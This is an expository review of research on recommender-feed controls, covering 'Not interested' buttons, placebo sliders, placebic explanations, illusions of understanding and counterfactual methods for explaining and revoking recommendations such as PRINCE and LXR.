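### Forty presses on one topic

Two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, another team got a very different result for the same button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos from one of four groups of channels: alt-right, anti-religious, left-wing or right-wing. Each account then tried one way of removing the topic from its recommendations, 40 times in a row.

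| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |

The difference in persistence probably explains much of the gap. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, possibly on unrelated subjects. They also kept using YouTube normally and may have watched videos similar to the ones they rejected. The automated accounts concentrated on one topic and did nothing else. Pressing the button once may change little, but pressing it repeatedly could clear most of a topic from the homepage.

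The results also depend on which recommendations the researchers measured. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of any control on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla included those recommendations in its totals and also found that the controls did less there than on the homepage. YouTube probably relies more on the current video to choose these recommendations.

The two studies also differ on which button works best. "Don't recommend channel" did best in Mozilla's test. In the automated test, it removed nearly everything from the rejected channels but left similar videos from other channels. Mozilla's test would favour this button, since a rejected video and a similar recommendation often come from the same channel. That can't be the whole explanation, because the button also did best when Mozilla counted only pairs from different channels.

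Both datasets are from 2022, and Liu and colleagues collected only ten homepage recommendations at a time from five accounts for each combination of topic and control. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to YouTube today. The finding that results depend on how often people use the controls and which page they look at is likely to hold for longer.

### Finding the control

Many people never press these buttons because they don't know they exist. In a survey that Liu and colleagues adjusted to represent adult YouTube users in the United States, 44% were unaware of "Not interested". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, which was one of the weaker controls in both studies. On TikTok, "Not interested" appears only when a user holds a finger on the video or opens the share menu.

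*They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025) reports interviews with 14 people about removing unwanted videos from TikTok. Only two had used "Not interested", though the group had tried many other tactics. Some filtered out keywords, but videos of the same genre still appeared. A single search affected one person's feed for weeks. The paper calls this kind of experience "algorithmic persistence". Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that people who want to change their feeds may overlook the control made for that purpose.

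*Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020) asked 75 people whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, of which 24 were real and 11 were invented. Participants got 23 right on average, one fewer than they would have by answering "yes" every time. Once the researchers allowed for such answering habits, 51% did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

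The researchers then asked 36 other people to find particular settings, such as one that gives a friend priority in the News Feed. Everyone whose session they could analyse had trouble with at least one task, often because a menu that looked right didn't contain the setting. When the researchers showed them the settings, 94% changed at least one, so not using a control is weak evidence that someone doesn't want it.

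People who found a setting did not always understand it. Eight participants thought that turning off ad personalisation, or removing advertisers or interests, would reduce the number of ads, but it didn't. Hsu and colleagues note that in earlier research, people who had switched their News Feed to chronological order didn't know that Facebook would switch it back after a while, so they could later be reading a ranked feed without realising it.

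Mozilla's extension offers some evidence that people give more feedback when the button is easier to see. Volunteers who saw its one-click button gave about 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. These figures exclude the heaviest users, whose behaviour varied too much for a clear comparison.

### Why rejected topics come back

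Pressing "Not interested" may exclude less than the user intended. According to *CoNRec* (2026), a paper on modelling dislikes, current recommenders typically remove a disliked item permanently. A system that does this can still show the user dozens of similar videos.

Other actions have a wider scope. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape recommendations on Chinese apps, classifies feedback by the narrowest range of content it could apply to. Sharing a post applies to at least that post, while searching for information applies to a whole class of content. People usually don't mean these searches as feedback. If a feed treats a search as interest in a topic but applies a rejection to only one video, users will have to reject many videos to undo the effect of one search.

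Viewing also produces far more data than buttons do. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The average user in the records watched 7,417 videos, but only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any. Unless each press counts for much more than a view, it will have little influence. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), the audit by Boeker and Urman that Mosnar and colleagues later repeated, adds that people can withdraw a like but cannot "unwatch" a video. Someone who watches a disturbing clip for a few seconds too long may be shown more like it.

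The effect of pressing "Not interested" may fade. Whether the topic then returns depends on how fast the user's recorded interest in it also fades. In a made-up example, a feed's cooking score rises by 1 point for every cooking video watched and falls by 10 for every press of "Not interested". A user who has watched 40 cooking videos has a score of 40. One press lowers it to 30, which she may not notice, and three more bring it to 0.

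If the points from watching and from pressing both halve every 30 days, they cancel out and the score stays at 0. But if the points from pressing halve every 10 days instead, only 5 of those 40 remain after a month, while 20 of the 40 from watching remain. The score rises to 15, and cooking videos return even though she has done nothing.

Mozilla's data don't suggest that the effect fades this quickly on YouTube. The controls' effect did not differ significantly whether it was measured within a week of the rejection, within four weeks or later. Recommendations similar to the rejected video did become rarer overall as time passed, perhaps because YouTube lets old interests fade or because different videos became popular. One volunteer complained in Mozilla's report that the algorithm seemed unable to remember a lesson for very long, but a button that prevents only one unwanted video in ten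 would give the same impression even if its effect never faded.

### Stating what a press will do

Users cannot tell these causes apart because, as Guo and Wei found, few controls state what they will change or for how long. A user who sees another cooking video after pressing the button may conclude that the button is broken, even though it removed one video as designed. Or she may decide that she needs to press it more often, which will not solve the problem.

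Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling presses "Not interested" on a betting video and reads: "We will hide this video. Other betting videos may still appear." He knows he needs a different tool, such as a keyword filter. If he instead reads "We will show you fewer betting videos for 30 days, unless you watch one to the end", he knows to swipe past any that still appear and to press again in a month. If betting videos fill half his feed the next day, he also knows the platform has not done what it said.

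Such a message is a prospective explanation, and it makes the control testable. For example, the name "Don't recommend channel" makes the button's scope clear, so Mozilla could test it by counting later recommendations from rejected channels. These made up 0.4% of recommendations in the control group and 0.1% with the button, a large reduction, but the name implies there should be none. Nobody could test "Not interested" in a similar way, because it isn't clear what the button is supposed to do.

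Explaining clearly what the controls do might also encourage people to use them. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier usability study in which people avoided YouTube's controls because they were unsure of the effects. They add that some users believe the effects are irreversible. A stated time limit or an undo button would address that fear.

In June 2025, TikTok announced a keyword filter that also catches similar words, and said users would be able to see and select the words included (TikTok, 2025). A user who blocks "betting" could then check whether the filter also covers "parlay", a type of combined bet. Such a filter still depends on the words attached to a video, so it may miss a betting video that uses none of the blocked words.

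Stating the effect of "Not interested" would be harder. A large model that learns from every press may have no fixed period after which a press stops affecting recommendations, and no category that matches what the user means by "betting". The platform could measure the average effect with test accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and publish the result. Or it could enforce an exact rule with a separate filter after the model, though this might hide some videos the user would have liked. None of the experiments above tested whether people steer their feeds better when a button's label gives the scope and duration of its effect.

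### Rejections that should expire

Some fading may be good for users. A woman who rejects wedding videos after a break-up may want them when she gets engaged three years later, and by then she may have forgotten pressing the button. Several people in the Facebook study had forgotten their own settings, and one was surprised to find they had unfollowed their mother. *CoNRec* points out that permanent filtering also prevents the system from learning that someone's tastes have changed, because an item that never reappears can't receive new feedback.

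This is a good argument against making every rejection permanent, but it doesn't justify hiding how long a rejection lasts. The woman who is tired of weddings and the man who is trying to stop gambling press the same button, but they need it to work for different lengths of time. A platform could let rejections fade by default and let users choose "until I change this" instead. It could also ask before a topic returns: "You hid betting videos in March. Keep hiding them?" The question would remind the man of gambling, but less vividly than a video would.

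The right response is harder to determine when someone watches a rejected topic again. The accounts that went back to watching cooking videos may represent people who have become interested in cooking again, in which case TikTok was right to respond. But a man who watches a betting video to the end three weeks after rejecting the topic may be doing what he pressed the button to prevent. The two viewings look the same in the data. Asking him would settle the question, while assuming he has changed his mind would let a moment's attention override a deliberate decision.

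## Experiments with placebo sliders and empty explanations

Testing whether people would feel in control of a ranking that ignored their wishes requires a control that doesn't work. The "Not interested" buttons on TikTok and YouTube are unsuitable because they do change the feed, though often less than users expect. Medical researchers solve a similar problem with placebos, such as sugar pills. If patients feel better after taking one, a drug can't be the reason. A placebo control looks like an ordinary setting but doesn't have the effect described on its label, so any sense of having steered the feed with it is false.

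Researchers have tested explanations in the same way, using sentences that have the form of a reason but contain no information.

### A slider that shuffled the feed

Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, built an experimental feed with settings whose effects were hard to check, including a popularity slider. The working slider selected posts by popularity, while the placebo selected them at random. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put the gain from the placebo slider at about one point on a seven-point scale, a figure they got from Vaccaro.

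Users also often took responsibility when the feed didn't match their expectations, whether the controls worked or were random. Suppose a woman moves the slider to "popular" and sees a post with three likes. If she decides that she misunderstood the setting, rather than that the slider is broken, she has no reason to complain or to look for a control that works. This harms her agency more than a little undeserved satisfaction does.

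The same paper reports that existing controls on the platforms people normally used made little difference to their satisfaction, and that people often relied on improvised methods such as scrolling quickly. This is hard to reconcile with a large placebo effect. Vaccaro's (2020) dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that letting users appeal moderation decisions did not make a platform seem fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, so evidently not every opportunity to intervene reassures people.

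### Four reasons a broken slider might please people

Satisfaction with the random slider could have risen for reasons unrelated to a belief in its powers. Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, designed an experiment to separate four possible mechanisms. Their 762 participants came from a panel that represents American households, and each browsed a Twitter feed on a computer for 60 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned them to five conditions:

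- a chronological feed with no setting (66 people);
- a shuffled feed with no setting (66);
- a chronological feed with a working popularity slider (254);
- a chronological feed with a placebo slider (226);
- a chronological feed with a button labelled "Swap first two threads" (150).

The working slider had seven positions, each showing a seventh of the feed, grouped by number of likes. The placebo slider divided the feed into seven random parts. Both sliders were off at first, so people who ignored them saw the same kind of chronological feed as people who had no slider. This let the researchers measure the effect of merely having a slider on the screen.

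| Mechanism | Why people would be more satisfied | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | They expect the slider to improve the feed, and notice whatever fits | People who use a slider feel more in control, and are more satisfied as a result |
| Clicking | They have learned to associate clicking with pleasant results | Any click raises satisfaction but not the feeling of control, even a click that only swaps two threads |
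| Sovereignty | They value being able to act | Having a slider raises satisfaction and the feeling of control even in people who don't use it |
| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more varied and surprising | People like a shuffled feed better than a chronological one when neither has a setting |

If randomness were the cause, the "placebo" would have really improved the feed. Only the expectations and sovereignty mechanisms involve a feeling of control, so only they could support the idea of a false sense of oversight.

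### One minute with the slider

Average satisfaction barely differed between the five conditions. The largest gap, between people who had a shuffled feed with no setting and people who had the working slider, was about 0.13 points when converted to a seven-point scale. The researchers estimated from their model a 96% probability that this gap was below 0.45 points. The gain from the placebo slider was therefore even smaller.

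The shuffled feed, the swap button and a slider that people left alone did not noticeably raise satisfaction. Only people who used a slider felt slightly more in control, which in turn made them slightly more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, where "feeling in control" means a score of at least 6 out of 8 on two questions. This pattern fits the expectations mechanism. But an estimated 88% of the people who used the placebo did not reach that score, so the illusion of control was not widespread.

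Even the rise from 8% to 12% may not be an effect of the slider. Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned people to have a slider, but people chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been people who feel in control anyway. The researchers adjusted for how much control participants generally believed they had over their lives, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also chose not to measure expectations, because asking about them can change them. The support for the expectations mechanism therefore comes mainly from the failure of the other proposed mechanisms.

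The estimated gain in perceived control was no larger for the working slider than for the placebo, which is more troubling than the size of the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two sliders felt the same, but there is no sign that people could tell them apart. Every tweet showed its number of likes, so people could have checked whether the slider worked.

People passing the time for a minute have little opportunity or reason to check what a slider does. The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 64 people used the placebo slider. The two questions about control correlated at just 0.36, so they may not measure the same thing. A server failed six days into the study, and nobody noticed until the study ended five weeks later. As a result, about 90% of participants saw tweets from a single pool that the researchers had meant to refresh daily. Because those tweets were stale,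 any slider may have had little room to improve the feed.

### Why the effect shrank

Most people in the main experiment never touched their slider, which complicates the comparison with 2018. The experiment cannot rule out that the roughly 30% who used one gained a full point of satisfaction, because the group's average would have risen by only 0.3 if everyone else had gained nothing.

The follow-up experiments come closer to doing so. They covered 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds, most of them recruited online in July 2023. About 64% of those given the working slider used it, so a one-point gain among users would have raised the group's average by about 0.6 points. The researchers found no average gain over having no setting, and their upper limit on the gain was 0.43 points. Some participants tried several versions in turn, as in the 2018 study, and others had a vaguer slider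 labelled only "Popularity". Neither change brought back the large effect.

The follow-ups did not test one difference that could explain the discrepancy. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so people without a slider saw only ten in all. Someone who moved the slider twice could have seen thirty, even if it selected them at random. The placebo slider would then have been useful because it gave people more to read. In the 2025 study everyone could keep scrolling, so a slider had less to add.

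The follow-ups also found tentative evidence of a sovereignty effect, in which people who had a slider but didn't use it reported more control than people who had none, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" may have meant "I could have changed the feed" to people who ignored the slider and "I did change the feed" to people who used it. With a placebo slider both beliefs are false, but the first is harder to correct because people who never try the slider don't see it fail.

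### Illusions of control outside feeds

The idea that choice creates an illusion of control goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer, who reported in 1975 that people valued a lottery ticket more if they had picked it themselves. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites a 1995 paper that reported four experiments, all of which failed to replicate such results. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, some people already believed that identical options were different and chose accordingly.

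The slider users may be a similar case. Someone who already believes that settings work is more likely to try one and to feel in control afterwards, so these users may have held that belief before they used the slider.

Expectations can affect how people judge their own results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI system would adapt word puzzles to them, though no such system existed. These people expected to do better, and in the second of two experiments they also rated their performance higher afterwards. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of people who expected no help.

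But high expectations can also make people harder to please. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all participants the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political content, which had no effect on the posts. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who accepted it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had received no offer. They may have judged the posts against a higher standard, or exaggerated their ratings to train the algorithm on what to remove.

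### Reasons that contain no information

Langer also ran the experiment that inspired research on empty explanations. A researcher approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue, 93% agreed.

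Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw informative explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

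| Explanations | Felt they understood how the app processed the data | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Informative | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, the small differences between placebic and informative explanations aren't meaningful. The gap between either kind of explanation and none is large enough to take seriously, at least for the ratings. People given informative explanations did report somewhat stronger trust. Six strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group.

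The choice of salad is harder to interpret. In one placebic sentence, people read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the sentence also contains a promise of the best result, which people without explanations never saw. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise alone.

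The informative explanations were not faithful either, because the app had no algorithm. The researchers had set the recommendations in advance and written explanations to fit them. People trusted these explanations much as they might trust true ones, and the danger is that users could trust TikTok's inaccurate explanations in the same way.

Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI system's prediction to help them. Plausible but unfaithful explanations did not lead more people to follow the AI, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People can form their own opinion of a song, but few can work out which lunch will lead to the most weight loss. Empty explanations probably have the most influence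 when people have little else to base a judgement on.

Eiband and colleagues propose that future studies compare real explanations with placebic ones, which contain no useful information, as well as with no explanation. Without the placebic comparison, a rise in trust could come from the mere presence of an explanation rather than its content. Several of the studies of films, art and feeds have this limitation because they compared an explanation only with no explanation. In the Facebook experiment by Rader and colleagues, even explanations that disclosed nothing about how the feed worked made people feel more aware of how it worked.

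### Understanding that fails a test

People can also gain too much confidence from explanations that do contain information. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works until someone asks them to explain it, and then they rate their understanding lower.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who used an AI system that came with explanations. Participants played private lenders on a loan website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependants. In a table of 16 loan requests, red shading marked the facts that had raised a borrower's predicted risk and blue shading marked those that had lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. These are local explanations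 because each row concerns one borrower.

Forty people took part with a supervisor present and 107 took part online. At each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
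| After predicting the model's output for new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but less than they thought. By the end, the online group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanations.

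The supervised group became less confident as soon as they had to put their understanding into words. The online group spent less time on each stage and did slightly worse. Their confidence fell only after the test, when the results appeared, so people may need to see the right answers before they notice a gap in their knowledge.

The study doesn't show whether the explanations left people better informed, because everyone who took the test had seen them. Part of the final drop may also be an ordinary reaction to a low score. And questionnaires don't always overstate how much explanations help. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a study in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding of the model without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it.

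Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak report in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that the mere prospect of an explanation can create an illusion of understanding how an algorithm works. If this holds for feeds, TikTok's panel could reassure people who know it is there but never open it.

### From meals and loans to feeds

Neither the meal study nor the loan study involved a feed or gave people a way to change the algorithm. Their results are about trust and understanding, so they are only indirect evidence about control.

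The meal study is probably weak evidence about whether an empty reason would make people like a video more, because they can watch the video and judge for themselves. They have no such way to judge why it appeared, so a line such as "We chose this because we think it is relevant to you" could plausibly satisfy them, as the placebic sentences satisfied the diet planners. But the planners had to read their explanations to finish the task, while TikTok viewers have to look for the panel.

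The loan study applies better to feeds. Its participants struggled to understand the whole model correctly from explanations of single cases, although the model used only seven facts and they could study it for up to ten minutes. Feeds use far more signals, and a viewer usually sees one short reason at a time. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes people drawing unsupported conclusions about a whole model from local explanations, and about single cases from global ones. A viewer who reads "you liked similar videos" a few times could likewise conclude that likes largely determine her feed.

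The lenders found out they were wrong because the researchers showed them the right answers. People using a feed get no such correction, so they can hold a mistaken theory of how it ranks posts for years. But the researchers had asked the lenders to try to understand the model. Most people who scroll through a feed aren't trying to understand it, and may have no strong opinion about how it works.

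### The evidence for a false sense of oversight

It now seems unlikely that a fake setting makes people much happier with a feed, though a reader of the slider research before 2025 could reasonably have believed it does. The newer study had a more representative sample and removed an important confound, and its follow-ups make a gain of a full point unlikely even among people who used the slider. A company that added a useless slider to please its users would probably see very little benefit.

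The evidence that people fail to notice a useless control has held up better. In the 2018 study, participants made excuses for it, and in the 2025 study, those who used it reported feeling at least as much in control as those who used the working one. Neither result requires a large placebo effect. People can have a false sense of oversight if they hold even a modest, unexamined belief that the setting works roughly as described, and that belief is enough to stop them from looking for another setting.

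Participants in the 2025 study did not have to say whether they thought their slider worked. In a more direct test, each person would use both a working slider and a placebo for a week, then say which one was real. If about half chose correctly, they would be unable to tell the two apart, whatever their satisfaction scores. Asking how confident they were in their choice would then measure the false belief itself.

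The test should also include a setting with a delayed effect. The sliders changed the feed at once, but many real settings act slowly or out of sight, which makes a failure harder to detect. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether users would keep believing in such settings for longer or never feel in control at all.

A fake control would be easier to detect if users could see what each control had done. In the study that introduced *PILOT*, ten people compared three sets of controls for designing their own Bluesky feeds. They cared more about being able to verify and repair the results than about having more controls. A popularity slider could let users verify its effect with one line of text, such as "Typical likes per post: 12 before, 340 now". With the placebo slider, the second number would have stayed close to the first.

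## Counterfactual explanations of past and future recommendations

A platform can also make a before-and-after comparison, like the one suggested for the popularity slider, for a single like or view. It runs its model on the user's history with and without that action, and the difference between the two lists of recommendations gives a counterfactual explanation. The platform can do this for something the user did last month or is about to do.

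In *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations*, Tan, Ge and colleagues (2023) built a system that offers both kinds of explanation. A retrospective explanation shows a user who dislikes a recommended item which past actions led to it, and the user can undo those actions to remove the item. A prospective explanation shows a user who has just liked a video which items that like will add to later recommendations, and the user can then take it back.

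### Removing actions from a history

The system works with recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Its parts are:

- S, the user's history, which contains the last T items the user interacted with (T was 100 in the experiments);
- Δ, the removal vector, a row of T zeros and ones in which each 1 marks an action to revoke;
- S*, the history that remains when the system blanks out the marked actions;
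- R, the top K recommendations based on S, and R*, the new top K based on S*;
- G, the items in R that the user wants to get rid of.

Complexity is the share of the history that the user has to revoke:

complexity = (number of ones in Δ) / T

For someone with fewer than 100 past actions, T is the actual number. Accuracy is the overlap between the items that disappeared and the items the user wanted to disappear:

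accuracy = |(R \ R*) ∩ G| / |(R \ R*) ∪ G|

R \ R* is the set of items in the old list that are not in the new one. Accuracy is 1 if exactly the unwanted items disappear, and it falls with every wanted item that also disappears.

Suppose a woman has watched a ghost film, two zombie films, a heist film and a romantic comedy. Her top three recommendations now include a horror film she doesn't want. The scores below are invented.

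| Candidate | Score now | After revoking the ghost film | After revoking both zombie films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Thriller | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Comedy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drama | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Western | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Top three** | Horror, thriller, comedy | Comedy, drama, western | Thriller, comedy, drama |
| **Complexity** | | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
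| **Accuracy** | | 1/2 | 1 |

Revoking the ghost film takes one click, but it removes the thriller she wanted as well as the horror film. Only one of the two removed films was unwanted, so accuracy is 1/2. Revoking the zombie films takes two clicks and removes only the horror film.

To choose between such options, Tan and colleagues set up a constrained optimisation:

minimise complexity − γ × accuracy, on condition that the unwanted item is not in R*

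The number γ determines how much extra revoking is worthwhile to protect the wanted items. Revoking the ghost film scores 0.2 − 0.5γ and revoking the zombie films scores 0.4 − γ. Lower scores are better, so revoking the zombie films is better when γ is above 0.4.

### Searching for the right actions

The system can try all 32 subsets of five past actions, but 100 actions have more than 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to try. Tan and colleagues offer two shortcuts.

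The greedy search revokes one action at a time. At each step it tries every remaining action and picks the one that gives the lowest value of

h = (score of the unwanted item) − γ₁ × (sum of the scores of the other items in R)

The search stops when the unwanted item leaves the list. With γ₁ = 1, revoking the ghost film gives 0.40 − (0.45 + 0.70) = −0.75. If each zombie film accounts for 0.20 of the horror film's score, revoking one gives 0.70 − (0.80 + 0.70) = −0.80, which is lower, so the search revokes a zombie film first. The horror film is still in the top three, so the search revokes the other zombie film too. With γ₁ = 0, the search would not take the wanted films into account, and it would revoke the ghost film and stop after one step.

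The other shortcut, continuous relaxation, lets each entry of Δ take any value between 0 and 1, as if a user could revoke 30% of a viewing. Small changes in Δ then produce small changes in the scores, so the system can improve Δ gradually with the methods that engineers use to train neural networks. It minimises

(sum of the entries of Δ) + λ × (penalty − γ₂ × average score of the wanted items)

The penalty is positive until the unwanted item scores below the last item on the list by a set margin. The paper prints a plus sign before γ₂, but that would reward the system for pushing wanted items down, so it has to be a minus. Afterwards, the system revokes every action with an entry above 0.5. This rounding can undo the solution, so the system has to check that the item disappears.

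The system can produce a prospective explanation without a search. It adds the new action to the history, runs the model again and lists the items that have entered the top K.

### Results for simulated users

Tan and colleagues tested the retrospective explanations with two recommenders on two public datasets, MovieLens film ratings and Yelp business reviews, using the records of 1,000 users from each. They compared the greedy search with revoking actions at random and with revoking those most similar to the unwanted item first. The table shows complexity, then accuracy, for top-five lists.

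| Data and recommender | Random | Most similar first | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, SASRec | 30%, 42% | 12%, 46% | 5%, 65% |
| MovieLens, GRU4Rec | 30%, 42% | 15%, 46% | 6%, 59% |
| Yelp, SASRec | 32%, 39% | 15%, 47% | 8%, 68% |
| Yelp, GRU4Rec | 50%, 41% | 33%, 46% | 20%, 60% |

Random revoking was meant to represent people who experiment until they like the list, but most people would guess that watching horror films leads to more horror recommendations, so their choices wouldn't be random. The similarity method is probably closer to what a sensible user would do unaided, and the greedy search beat it in all four cases. The greedy search's explanations contained 3.48 past actions on average, few enough to read. Relaxation did worse in most comparisons and found a working explanation only 47% to 82% of the time.

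This test had no human participants. The researchers picked a recommended item, called it unwanted and treated the rest of the list as wanted. The results show that the method can remove one item from a list fairly cleanly. They don't show that people would understand the explanation, agree to revoke the actions or prefer the new list.

The accuracy measure also doesn't account for what replaces the original recommendation. If another horror film replaces the first one, accuracy is a perfect 1, though the woman in the example probably wouldn't feel she had got what she wanted. People who press "Not interested" have the same problem when a platform hides one video but not others on the same topic.

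The researchers also simulated the use of prospective explanations. They held back the last part of each user's record and let the model see one more action. They assumed the user would have revoked this action if none of the items it added to the list were among the user's next 20 real choices. They then tested whether revoking it helped the model predict a later choice.

For these users on MovieLens, SASRec's top ten included the right film in 21.04% of cases, up from 19.95%. GRU4Rec's figure rose from 20.74% to 20.94%, and the changes on Yelp were smaller still or zero. Revoking the action for everyone lowered SASRec's figure on MovieLens from 22.65% to 19.05%, so the choice of what to revoke matters. Tan and colleagues go too far in taking the gains as proof that such control makes better recommendations more likely. The simulated users based their decisions on their own future choices,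 which real users don't know. Not choosing something also doesn't always mean disliking it, since people may never have come across it.

### The smallest set of actions behind a recommendation

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) had already defined an explanation as the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would put a different item at the top. Its recommender treats users, products, reviews and categories as points in a network. An imaginary walker starts at the user and follows links at random, for example to a camera she reviewed and then to other products in its category. At each step, the walker has a 15% chance of jumping back to the user. The system recommends the product the walker visits most often among those the user hasn't interacted with.

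PRINCE compares the recommended product with one possible replacement at a time. For each of the user's actions, it calculates how much the action favours the recommended product over the replacement. In the paper's example, one action favours the recommended product by 0.095 and another favours the replacement by 0.022. The total is 0.073, so the recommended product ranks higher. Without the first action, the total is −0.022 and the replacement ranks higher. PRINCE removes actions in order, starting with the one that most favours the recommended product, until the total turns negative. It does this for each possible replacement and keeps the shortest list of removed actions.

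In this type of recommender, removing one action doesn't change which product each remaining action favours, or how strong those actions are relative to each other. PRINCE therefore always finds the smallest set of actions without trying every combination. Tan and colleagues used neural networks, in which the effect of one action can depend on the others, so their greedy search only approximates the best answer.

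With five candidate products, PRINCE's explanations used an average of 3.41 user actions on data from Amazon and 1.66 on data from the book site Goodreads. The Amazon average fell from 5.09 with three candidates to 1.80 with twenty, because a larger group is more likely to contain a product that can easily overtake the top one. Such short explanations can be odd. One user learned that a baby stroller topped the list because of a high rating for a storage unit, and that a device for streaming television would otherwise have replaced it. PRINCE at least shows the replacement, so the user can decide whether the change is worth making.

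Ghazimatin and colleagues also surveyed 500 online workers. Of these, 70% found explanations based on the user's own actions more useful than ones that traced a path through other customers, and about 75% had privacy concerns about appearing in other people's explanations. In a separate test, workers imagined being the customer and rated PRINCE's explanations 1.91 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.78 for the paths, where 2 meant "partially useful". None of the workers saw their own recommendations or revoked any actions.

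### When the list of reasons gets long

These methods do less well on other recommenders. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) extended the approach to neural networks with a method called ACCENT. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods and a newer one, LXR, on three datasets, using a common type of recommender that represents users and items as lists of numbers. LXR trains a second model to estimate how much each past action contributed to a recommendation.

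| Method | Cases in which the item left the top three | Average number of actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 14–21% | 0.4–10.3 |
| ACCENT | 18–27% | 0.5–1.0 |
| LXR | 71–81% | 1.8–11.2 |

PRINCE's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it depends on the random walk. PRINCE is also designed only to replace the top item, which may then fall no further than second place. LXR did much better but needed about 11 films per explanation on MovieLens.

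In *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026) set a stricter test by requiring the item to fall ten places. In most of their conditions, most users would have had to remove more than five past items, which the researchers expect to be too many to understand easily. A better search would not shorten these explanations much: for MovieLens users whose explanations were already fairly short, trying every combination gave an average of 7 films, compared with 8 to 10 for LXR.

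The same study found that two methods often picked different films to explain the same recommendation. Both sets can be correct, because removing either set lowers the item's ranking. But someone who reads "because you liked A and B" may conclude that C played no part, when removing C and D would also have lowered it. An accurate wording would be "removing A and B is one way to stop this recommendation".

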